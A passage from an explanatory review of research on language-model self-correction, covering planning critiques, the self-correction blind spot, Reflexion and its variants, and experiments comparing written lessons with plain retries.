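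A single attempt solved 40% of the problems, the self-critique loop solved 55%, and a loop with an outside plan checker called VAL solved 88%. The paper's abstract describes self-critique as diminishing performance, which is true only in comparison with the VAL loop. Self-critique did better than a single attempt, although Valmeekam and colleagues note that the extra chances to write a plan could account for some of the gain.

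The weak point was GPT-4's verdict on whether a plan was valid. It had approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans. That 84% overstates how often it approves invalid plans in general, because the loop stops at the first approval and wrongly approved plans collect among the final ones. Stechly and colleagues also tested the verdict separately on 500 Blocksworld plans, where GPT-4 approved 19% of the invalid plans and rejected 15% of the valid ones. Wrong approvals do far more damage in the loop than in a single verdict, because GPT-4 has up to 15 chances to approve an invalid plan.

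Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to three more domains. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld but disguises the vocabulary, so an action might be "succumb object a". They also varied the feedback that the model received from a reliable checker after a failure. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved.

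| Domain | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names first error | Checker names all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | not tested |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Self-critique worsened results in every domain but Blocksworld. In graph colouring, this was because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and carried on until the rounds ran out. Its written critiques cited connections that did not exist in the network. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression came to 24 and then marked it as wrong.

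Both papers conclude that the content of a critique makes little difference as long as the verdict is reliable. The table supports that conclusion in three domains but not in Blocksworld. In those three domains, Stechly and colleagues also found that repeating the original question until the checker accepted an answer worked about as well as giving feedback. In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The earlier study also found an increase there, from 74% to 86%, but it used 50 problems per condition, so the difference was only six problems.

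In Mystery Blocksworld, which removes the familiar words, the same kind of feedback about the same kind of problem brought no improvement. A possible explanation is that specific criticism helps only when the model can already reason in the terms the criticism uses. However, no condition had more than ten successes, so the comparison is too weak to confirm this.

Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, the one domain where GPT-4 was passably accurate at judging plans. GPT-4 scored 55% with self-critique, compared with 42% when Stechly and colleagues sampled 15 plans and took the most common one, which also needs no outside checker. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) presents self-critique as a way to improve plans, and the GPT-4 results are too old to rule that out for later models.

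### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

By 2025, some researchers had begun to ask whether models lacked the ability to correct themselves or had it but did not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model could then continue, or in the user's message. When asked for 1 + 1, a model might stop without correcting "The answer is 3" if those words were already in its reply, but the same model explained that the answer was 2 when the user supplied them.

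Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faults in long mathematical solutions.

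Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, the open model Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% correct answers to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with the mode on. "Wait" contains no information about what the error is or where it is. If a scaffold inserts the word, the scaffold triggers the revision, but the model finds and fixes the error. Much of a long reflection prompt's effect might therefore come from interrupting the model rather than from the questions in the prompt.

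Huang and colleagues also interrupted the model, but their review prompts made it worse. The results differ because Huang and colleagues interrupted right answers as well as wrong ones. Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so telling the model to reconsider can hardly do harm. Tsui's experiment shows that "Wait" can raise the share of errors that a model fixes, but it does not measure how many right answers the word would turn wrong, which is the other side of the inequality.

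Tsui acknowledges that the size of the blind spot also depends on the use of artificial errors. When he took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. He regards this as a lower bound on what they had the knowledge to catch. That is still far below 64.5%, which suggests that for most naturally occurring errors, a model either lacks the knowledge to catch the error or needs more help than attributing it to someone else provides.

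Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly showed a blind spot near zero or slightly below it. One exception was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It got 90.6% of trivial tasks right when the user supplied the error but 46.2% when the error was in its own reply, which gives a blind spot of 49%. Tsui attributes the general pattern to training data. Ordinary instruction data contain hardly any words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while the reasoning data he examined usually contain dozens per example. Brief extra training on such reasoning data removed most of the blind spot in one model.

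He also looked for the cause in the internal activity of two small models. He computed the average difference between their activity when the error came from the user and when it came from the model. Shifting the activity towards the "user" pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, which is good evidence that the apparent speaker matters in itself. "Wait" barely moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

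### Tasks where a second look helps

The clearest results against the sceptical view come from tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks, without tools, answer keys or human comments. In one benchmark, SAT, the model must assign true or false to each variable in a long logical formula so that the whole formula holds. There are too many combinations to try them all, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the formula clause by clause.

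Another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), consists of expert-level questions, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice ones. A model can check its answers to these only against its own knowledge. The table compares the two benchmarks, showing accuracy before and after revision and the share of initially correct answers that revision made wrong, calculated from the paper's breakdown of outcomes.

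| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT right answers broken | HLE accuracy | HLE right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.5% | 13.5 → 20.0 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.7% | 16.5 → 23.5 | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27% |

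(For Gemini Pro, the SAT figures come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the HLE figures from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

On SAT, the models fixed between half and all of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right ones. This difference matters more than the rise in accuracy, because it shows that the models must have been distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that merely started again would have replaced many of its right answers with wrong ones. This is intrinsic self-correction in the full sense, and it refutes any blanket claim that models cannot do it. The study did not compare the loop with other methods that use the same amount of computation, so another method might have improved accuracy as much.

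On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose even though it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only about 12% of its wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to lose. Four of the five models began below 20%, the score expected from blind guessing on five-option questions, so even random changes could have raised their scores. Only the gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. Stav and colleagues report that models lost at most 13.25% of right answers on the harder benchmarks, but they calculate this as a share of all questions. The loss is much larger as a share of the answers that were initially right, as Haiku's 77% shows.

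The remaining benchmarks fall in between. On BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, all five models improved by 1.4 to 11.7 points on the tasks without answer options, but two got slightly worse on the tasks with them. The researchers had two language models rate how verifiable the answers to each BBEH task are, and the average gain from revision tended to rise with that rating (a rank correlation of 0.65). On film recommendation, where there is little to verify, models gained nothing or lost accuracy. Because the ratings come from language models, the exact correlation deserves less trust than the general pattern.

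In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, so changing the clue is a change of strategy. When the scaffold asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its first clue, it replaced the clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A log of those games would show constant replanning, nearly all of it in response to the prompt. The other four models improved at Codenames, two of them significantly, so this pattern is specific to Claude Haiku 4.5 on this task.

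### Where the claim still holds

The claim that intrinsic self-correction fails is still a fair summary for models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation on school mathematics, everyday multiple-choice questions and most of the formal puzzles. On these tasks, a review without outside feedback either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. Blocksworld is the exception among the planning domains. For newer models, the claim is false on SAT and too strong for open-ended reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It still describes their results on hard multiple-choice questions reasonably well, because they did not reliably keep their correct answers, even when their scores went up.

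*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models, both reasoning and ordinary, tended to become less accurate as their self-correction grew longer. A longer critique from a small model could therefore be a sign of lower accuracy, though readers may take it for a more careful one.

The name of the test has become slightly misleading for strong reasoning models, because such a model may already have doubted and replaced several answers before it gives its first visible one. A prompt to review that answer tests only whether another pass helps. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point about the reasoning models in its own experiments, and argues for judging each combination of model, task and procedure separately. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made only small gains, including little more than a point on BBEH, perhaps because it had already done most of its correcting.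 Developers have since released stronger models, which these experiments did not test, but the results give a reason to expect little from adding a review step to them.

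## Reflexion: turning a failed attempt into a written lesson

Unlike Self-Refine, which discards its critiques once the answer is finished, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) saves the critique for the agent's next attempt at the same task. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short paragraph about what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold then resets the task, and the model reads the paragraph before it acts again.

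The paper calls this verbal reinforcement. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Reflexion doesn't change the weights, so apart from random variation, only the text in the prompt differs from one attempt to the next.

### The loop, step by step

The design has three roles. An actor, usually a ReAct agent, chooses the actions, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes the lesson. The actor and the self-reflection model can be the same language model, and the evaluator may be a few lines of ordinary code. In the outline below, the right-hand column shows which role performs each step.

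```
memory = empty list                              scaffold
for each trial, up to a limit:                   scaffold
    reset the task                               scaffold
    until the attempt ends:
        action = actor(task, memory, history)    model
        observation = result of the action       environment
        add both to history                      scaffold
    verdict = evaluator(history)                 varies by task
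    if verdict is success: stop                  scaffold
    lesson = reflect(history, verdict, memory)   model, on request
    add lesson to memory; keep the newest 1-3    scaffold
```

The model chooses actions and, when the scaffold asks, writes a lesson. The first version of the paper expresses the second job as

reflection = LLM(sₜ, rₜ, [a₀, o₀, …, aₜ, oₜ], mem)

where sₜ is the state in which the attempt ended, rₜ is the reward, the bracket holds every action and observation so far, and mem holds the earlier lessons. The reward is only ever 0 or 1. Where a task offered a more detailed score, Shinn and colleagues discarded it to make the model work out for itself what had gone wrong. The model therefore learns that it failed but has to find the reason in its own record.

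People shaped the lessons in advance by giving the reflection prompt two examples of a failed attempt, each followed by an ideal reflection. An unsigned review of the released code, also titled *Reflexion*, quotes the request used after the agent fails a household task. The request asks for "a concise, new plan of action that accounts for your mistake" and ends with "New plan:". Like CRITIC's prompt, this wording presupposes a mistake.

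For most tasks, Reflexion includes the last three lessons in the next prompt, and for programming only one. Older lessons stay in the log, where the model no longer sees them. Each lesson is also used only for the task it was written about, so the agent gets better at one particular problem by repeating it, but does not use what it wrote about one kitchen when it works in another.

Reflexion's scaffold does not check whether the model follows its own lesson in the next trial. Acting on the plan is the only one of the five revision steps that Reflexion leaves to the model.

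### What counts as a failure

The event that triggers a reflection differs from task to task, and so does the source of the verdict.

ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as chilling a tomato or moving a knife to a cutting board. The game reports when the chore is complete, but it doesn't announce failure, so the scaffold needs some way to decide that an attempt is going nowhere. Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule for this:

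h = 1 if repeat(history) > Ω or t > ε, and h = 0 otherwise

Here repeat counts how often the agent has taken the same action and received the same response, and t is the number of actions so far. With Ω = 3 and ε = 30, the scaffold stops the trial and requests a reflection after more than three identical cycles or more than 30 actions. The rule replaces a person watching for signs that the agent is stuck. In another version, a language model classifies the attempt instead.

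The rule is crude because it can treat a methodical search as a failure. Walking to 16 closed cupboards and opening each one takes 32 actions, so the scaffold would mark the attempt as failed and prompt the agent to explain its mistake.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the scaffold marks an answer right only if it exactly matches the answer key. This is oracle feedback and has the problems already described. An example in the paper's appendix shows how much the key can contribute. The question is whether the singer Jonny Craig or the singer Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The model answers Doherty, and the scaffold marks this wrong, which leaves Craig as the only other option. In the second trial, the model writes that each man has been in seven bands but still concludes that Craig has been in more, and the scaffold marks this right.

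For programming, the model writes its own unit tests, which check that a function returns the expected output for a given input. The scaffold discards any test that isn't valid code, keeps up to six, and runs the program against them. A failed test triggers a reflection. This version needs no answer key, but its verdict depends on the quality of tests written by the same model that writes the program.

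### A mug, a desk lamp and a wrong diagnosis

A transcript in the paper shows how a lesson can help. The agent is in an ALFWorld bedroom with two desks, six drawers and six shelves. Its task is to examine a mug with the desk lamp, which in the game means holding the mug and switching on the lamp.

In the first trial, the model plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. It searches the drawers without success and goes to desk 1, where the game lists a lamp and a mug among the objects. The model takes the mug. It then considers where a lamp might be, even though the game has just listed one, and decides to start with desk 1. Nothing happens because it is already there. It moves on to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and twice tries to use it, and the trial fails.

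The model had overlooked the lamp on desk 1 and then hallucinated one on desk 2. Its reflection instead attributes the failure to the search order, stating that the model should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The reflection also records that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the next trial should start there.

In the second trial, the model goes straight to desk 1. It then repeats the plan from the first trial word for word, with the mug first and the lamp second. It takes the mug, writes the same plan once more, and switches on the lamp.

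The second trial uses the same order that the reflection criticised, so the log doesn't support Shinn and colleagues' account of this as an agent that recognised the flaw in its plan and corrected it. The agent succeeded the second time because it knew where the lamp was. The reflection's diagnosis was wrong but did no harm, because both objects were on the same desk and either order would have worked. A success after a reflection therefore does not show that the reflection correctly explained the failure.

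The lamp's location was also in the record of the first trial, so a scaffold could have passed it on without asking the model for an explanation. The code for *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) includes a setting that does this. For HotpotQA, an experimenter can give the next attempt nothing, the record of the last attempt, the reflection on it, or both. Comparing attempts given only the record with attempts given only the reflection separates the benefit of remembering from that of reflecting.

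Without lessons, the ReAct agent solved the mug task on its sixth trial. The reflection may well have saved four attempts, but with only one task, the difference could also be luck.

In a stranger HotpotQA example from the appendix, the model succeeds on its second trial despite a mistaken reflection. The question asks for the best-known role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* of an actor from the British television film *Grown-Ups*. In the first trial, the model looks up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who is not in the film's cast, and gives his role. The scaffold marks this wrong. In its reflection, the model writes that it searched for the wrong title and should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had just done. In the second trial, it looks up Sam Kelly, who is in the cast, and answers correctly. If it had followed its own lesson, it would probably have given the same wrong answer again.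 *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) later traced this danger in the logs of similar agents.

### The original results

Newer models have long since replaced the ones used in these experiments, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Each row gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Model | Without reflection | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, over repeated trials | GPT-3 | 75 | 97 |
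| HotpotQA, with a search tool | text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 |
| HotpotQA, with a search tool | GPT-3.5 | 26 | 38 |
| HotpotQA, with a search tool | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | GPT-4 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | GPT-4 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| Hard LeetCode problems | GPT-4 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval, Python | starchat-beta | 26 | 26 |

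(HumanEval, MBPP and LeetCode are collections of programming problems, and Python and Rust are programming languages. The LeetCode set has 40 problems, so its score doubled from three solved to six.)

Reflexion became famous for its result on ALFWorld, where the agent solved 63% of 134 tasks in its first trial and 97% (130 tasks) within 12 trials. The 97% includes every task the agent solved in any trial, so it is not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

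The comparison is fairer than many in this field because the baseline also received retries. When the rule called for a reflection, the baseline skipped it, reset the game and tried again. Without memory of earlier attempts, it levelled off at 75%. Shinn and colleagues ended each run when a further trial brought no new success, so the two agents may have had different numbers of attempts, but a 22-point gap is hard to attribute to that alone. Later studies have revisited the comparison with plain retries.

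The first version of the paper reports that plain retries solved no additional HotpotQA questions, while Reflexion went from 32 correct answers out of 100 to 54 over the same number of trials. Random variation between attempts would normally be enough to solve another question or two, so plain retrying was an unusually weak baseline here.

In the programming baselines, GPT-4 wrote one program per problem with no retries, while Reflexion could write tests, run them and rewrite the program several times. The rise from 80 to 91 on HumanEval therefore combines the effects of the tests, the extra attempts and the reflections.

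On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to false passes, in which a wrong program passes the model's own tests. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. But a false pass only ends the loop early, so it can't turn a right program into a wrong one. That can happen only when a right program fails the tests and the scaffold prompts the model to explain a mistake it did not make. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were right, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

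False passes were just as common on MBPP in Rust, where the score rose by 4.5 points, so they are an even less likely explanation for the drop in Python.

Reflexion brought no significant gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. The researchers stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They suggest that the task needs more varied exploration than the agent could manage. In ALFWorld, the observations show what the agent can do next, but in WebShop, an agent whose search returns the wrong products has to think of a different search. If the model can't do that, prompting it for a new plan will only produce a reworded version of the old one.

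Starchat-beta, a weaker open model, had the same average score over eight runs with Reflexion as without it. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models develop the ability to specify their own corrections. The result fits that conclusion, but a weak model could also fail to improve because it writes poor tests or can't carry out a good correction, and the average doesn't show which explanation is right.

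### Removing the tests or the reflection

Shinn and colleagues removed one part of the programming loop at a time to find out which mattered, testing on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Solved | Problems out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 60% | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 68% | 34 |

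Without tests, the model had no signal that a program already worked, so it kept rewriting until the rounds ran out and broke some correct programs. The same thing happened when Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its arithmetic without an answer key.

With tests but no reflection, the model was told which tests had failed and rewrote the program without first explaining the failure in words. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but according to the paper the rewritten programs didn't address them. Only the full version beat the single attempt. Shinn and colleagues take this as evidence that debugging by trial and error, without an explanation step, is ineffective on hard problems.

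The pattern is plausible, but the sample is very small. Each problem is worth two points, so neighbouring scores differ by only four problems. Even if adding reflection to the tests let the agent solve four more problems without losing any, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

The researchers chose Rust because its compiler prints long error messages with hints for fixing the program. Part of the diagnosis therefore came from the environment, and the model's reflection may have partly restated a hint.

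### Reflecting in the middle of an attempt

Later designs changed when the agent reflects, how strictly it has to follow the lesson, and how widely the lesson is applied. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) removed the reset between attempts. Its agent controls household devices, where an action such as unlocking a door can't simply be undone. After every action, another model call checks the record for confusion or repeated errors. If it finds any, the model writes a revised strategy, the scaffold adds it to the context, and the same attempt continues.

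The scaffold keeps a running reward r, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by each new verdict of 0 or 1, so a single 0 keeps r at 0 for the rest of the attempt. As printed, the algorithm then requests a new reflection after every later action, even if the agent has recovered, which makes the agent appear more reflective than it is.

On a set of difficult commands involving several devices, this version scored below plain ReAct for five of six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but the differences were about one point, well within sampling error. On 25 held-out tests of recovery from events such as power failures, it scored higher than ReAct for two models and lower for four, again without a clear difference. The researchers recommend agents for recovery tasks, but their results give no particular reason to add reflection to them.

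### Forcing the model to follow its lesson

In the mug example, the model ignored its own advice about the order of the search. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found a more harmful form of this problem in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*. Their agent worked on MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated computer tasks such as finding an entry in a menu. Even with a correction in its prompt, a strong model could repeat the same mistake, make another one before it reached the step being corrected, or alternate between two actions that had both failed.

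They therefore had the scaffold enforce the lesson. After a failure, the model must identify the earliest critical mistake in a fixed form, giving the step number and the action it should have taken. The scaffold stores this as a pair (aᵢ, aᵢ′), the wrong action at step i and its replacement. In the next trial, the scaffold replays the earlier actions and carries out aᵢ′ at step i without querying the model. If several clicks have already failed at that step, it blocks them by removing their labels from the screen description. It also deletes any lessons about later steps, because the change at step i may have made them obsolete. After step i, the model plans as usual.

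The scaffold also helps diagnose the failure. Shinn and colleagues told the model only that it had failed, but this scaffold's reflection prompt depends on how the attempt ended. If the last action left the screen unchanged, the prompt includes a note that the model probably used the wrong type of action.

On the search task, the agent succeeded in 20% of cases on the first trial and 72% within five. Across 11 tasks that span several screens, the average success rate rose from 73.5% to 87.3%. Li and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable output, so a plain retry would mostly have repeated the same failure, and the gains must come from the design. It is less clear how much the reflections contribute, because blocking a click forces the model to try something else even if the reflection is no help. The memory rules and the blocking each helped in tests on five tasks, but the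 published comparisons don't include blocking without reflection.

The model proposed the corrected action, but the scaffold ensured that it was carried out. In a log, this agent would seem to learn very faithfully from its mistakes, since the action appears exactly where the lesson placed it.

### Sharing lessons between tasks

Reflexion's lessons are specific to the task that produced them. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to develop more general rules. Its agent works through a set of training tasks with Reflexion, which leaves many pairs of a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. A language model compares the two attempts in each pair, looks for patterns across successful attempts at different tasks, and edits a shared list of rules.

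It has four operations for this. ADD creates a rule with a score of 2, EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its score by 1, UPVOTE also adds 1, and DOWNVOTE subtracts 1. The scaffold deletes a rule when its score reaches zero. The agent can therefore withdraw a bad lesson, whereas in Reflexion a false lesson stays in the prompt until newer ones push it out. For each new task, the scaffold puts the whole list into the prompt, along with records of successful attempts at similar tasks, and the agent gets one try.

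In ALFWorld, shared rules and examples of similar past successes raised a GPT-3.5 agent's success rate from 40% to 59% without any retries on the test tasks. Reflexion with the same model did slightly worse, going from 40% to 54% after three retries. Much of the first gain came from the examples, since the agent reached 55% with examples and no rules.

Rules mattered more on HotpotQA, where the success rate rose from 28% to 39%. GPT-4, rather than the acting model, wrote those rules. When GPT-3.5 wrote them instead, the agent reached only 32%, so most of the improvement depended on advice from a stronger model.

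Stored rules also make it harder to tell where a change of plan comes from. Zhao and colleagues describe an ALFWorld agent that picked up the wrong object, put it back and resumed its search for the right one. No reflection prompt interrupted it, so the recovery looks spontaneous in the log. But the shared list included a rule to reassess the situation and consider alternatives when an attempt makes no progress, and the researchers think this rule may have encouraged the behaviour. If so, the trigger was a rule that an earlier model call generated and the scaffold put in the prompt.

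Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the rule-writing model the reflections from the failed trials, along with the records of what had happened. The success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, close to the 28% of an agent with no rules. They suspect that some of the reflections described things that had not happened and so misled the rule-writing model.

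## Whether the written lesson beats simply trying again

An agent that fails, writes a lesson and then succeeds has had both the lesson and a second chance, and the second chance alone can be worth a great deal. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of completing a task at each attempt, it will complete it at least once in six attempts about 91% of the time without learning anything:

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91

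A fair test compares the reflecting agent with a memory-free retry, in which the same agent starts the task again without seeing any text from its earlier failures. Both versions should begin from the same failed attempt, so that neither gets a luckier start, and both should have the same number of attempts left. The retrying agent may still take a different route, because models usually generate text with some randomness.

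This control lets us split a reflecting agent's improvement into two parts. Let F be the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, R the share solved after memory-free retries, and L the share solved after the same number of attempts with lessons. Then

L − F = (R − F) + (L − R)

R − F is what the extra attempts achieve by themselves. L − R is what the lessons add, and it can be negative.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argued for strong baselines and attention to cost. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as showing that simply sampling again can match elaborate agents at writing code.

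### Six attempts with and without a lesson

Bai and colleagues designed their own experiment around the control. They gave three inexpensive models up to six trials at each task and stopped at the first success. They ran the first trial once and used its record for every version of the agent. If that trial failed, each version continued from there with five trials left and the same limit on actions.

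The tasks came from MiniWoB, a close relative of MiniWoB++, and WebShop. MiniWoB supplied 64 kinds of small computer task, with ten cases of each. Every retry on MiniWoB used a new example of the same kind of task, so details could change and a lesson had to carry over to the new example. WebShop supplied 100 shopping requests, and the agent retried the same request each time.

The score, called SR@6, is the percentage of tasks solved within six trials. The first-trial figures below follow from the number of first-trial failures.

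| Test and model | First trial | Six trials, no memory | Six trials, Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.5 | 87.3 | 88.9 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 61.7 | 82.5 | 85.9 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 62.3 | 82.5 | 81.2 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 45 | 51 | +6 (0 to +12) |
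| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 28 | 39 | 55 | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 33 | 50 | 46 | −4 (−12 to +4) |

On MiniWoB, most of the improvement came from retrying. GPT-5.4 nano gained 20.8 points from five retries and another 3.4 from the written lessons. On WebShop, the same model gained 11 points from retrying and another 16 from the lessons. With the lessons, it solved 19 requests that it had failed without them, and failed three that it had solved without them. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the study's 18 comparisons.

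The evidence that Reflexion harmed GLM-4.7-FlashX is much weaker. Both intervals for this model include zero, and on WebShop the difference comes from ten requests that only the retrying agent solved and six that only the reflecting agent solved. The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and a second run of the same agents on the same tasks might give somewhat different scores.

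The totals for actions and trials suggest that the lessons made all three models shop for longer. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 3.6 actions per WebShop trial without memory, barely enough to search, open a product and buy it, and 6.2 with lessons. The average also rose for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (4.9 to 8.2) and GLM-4.7-FlashX (5.5 to 7.6), though GLM-4.7-FlashX's results did not improve.

This raises the same doubt as Self-Refine's late instructions. Some of GPT-5.4 nano's gain might come from advice as general as "look at more products before you buy", which a programmer could have put in the first prompt. The study includes no agent with such a prompt, so we can't tell.

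The comparison matches the number of trials but not the amount of text the model processes. On WebShop, Reflexion used 3.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as plain retrying with GPT-5.4 nano, 3.1 times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.1 times as many with GLM-4.7-FlashX. For GPT-5.4 nano, the tokens Reflexion used would have been enough for about 15 memory-free trials per request instead of about four. It is an open question whether 15 trials would have closed the 16-point gap.

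WebShop also scored each purchase against a hidden target, and a failed purchase cost the agents nothing. A real shopper's agent would have neither advantage, so both six-trial scores are higher than it would likely achieve, although this doesn't bias the comparison between the two agents.

Other ways of storing lessons also gave mixed results. Bai and colleagues adapted two methods designed to carry notes from one task to another so that they learned only from failures at the current task. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a running sheet of notes, beat plain retrying in two of the six settings. ACE, which only adds entries to a playbook, did so in five. On WebShop with GLM-4.7-FlashX, both did worse than retrying. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 11 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

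They also tested a method of their own, VEX², that asks for something other than a diagnosis. After a failure, a model lists alternative approaches and divides the remaining trials among them. In one WebShop task, the agent had bought a foundation in the requested shade, MN4, but the shop marked the purchase as a failure. The Reflexion agent tried another product without selecting the shade, then bought the rejected product again in each of its last four trials. VEX² assigned no trials to that repeat purchase. Its agent kept the shade, chose a different product and succeeded at the second trial. (The researchers picked this example from cases where VEX² succeeded and Reflexion failed.)

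VEX² scored higher than plain retrying in all six settings, and the difference was significant in four. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, however, it solved only one more request than Reflexion (56 versus 55). Its results still need independent confirmation.

### Lessons written but not always shown

Bai and colleagues separated writing a lesson from using it by having a model write lessons that the scaffold sometimes left out of the next prompt. They tested an agent based on the older GPT-4o mini on ALFWorld's household tasks and HotpotQA's questions, varying how often it saw its stored reflections. At the two extremes, the agent always saw its reflections or never did. In the mixed versions, the model wrote a reflection after every eligible failure, and before each new trial the scaffold hid all the stored reflections with probability ε, set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Hidden reflections remained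 in storage and could reappear later.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the end of the first and last trials. ALFWorld has 134 tasks and HotpotQA has 100 questions.

| Test | Reflections | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Never shown | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 | not run |
| HotpotQA | Always shown | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | not run |
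| ALFWorld | Never shown | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| ALFWorld | Always shown | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |

On HotpotQA, retrying alone raised the score by 14 points, and the reflecting agent finished one point lower than the agent that only retried. On ALFWorld, the reflecting agent rose from 56.7% to 76.1%, a gain of 19.4 points. Retrying accounts for 17.9 of those points and the lessons for 1.5, or two tasks out of 134.

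How much of the improvement comes from retrying and how much from the lessons depends heavily on when the experiment stops. After three trials on ALFWorld, retrying had gained 10.5 points and the lessons had added another 8.9. In three further trials, the reflecting agent solved no more tasks, while the retrying agent solved ten more and nearly caught up. The reflections mainly made successes come sooner, which still matters if each attempt is slow or expensive.

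On ALFWorld, the retrying agent finished close to the 75% that Shinn and colleagues reported for plain retries, but the reflecting agent fell far short of their 97%. The large advantage they found for reflection did not carry over to this agent. The studies used different models. The earlier one also allowed twice as many trials, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap, since the newer agent had stopped improving by its third trial.

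Showing the agent its reflections about three-quarters of the time gave the best final score on ALFWorld (81.3%) but the worst on HotpotQA (45%). On ALFWorld, this agent had a significantly higher average success rate over the six trials than the agent that never saw its reflections, but its lead in final score was not significant. These results don't support a general rule for how often to show reflections.

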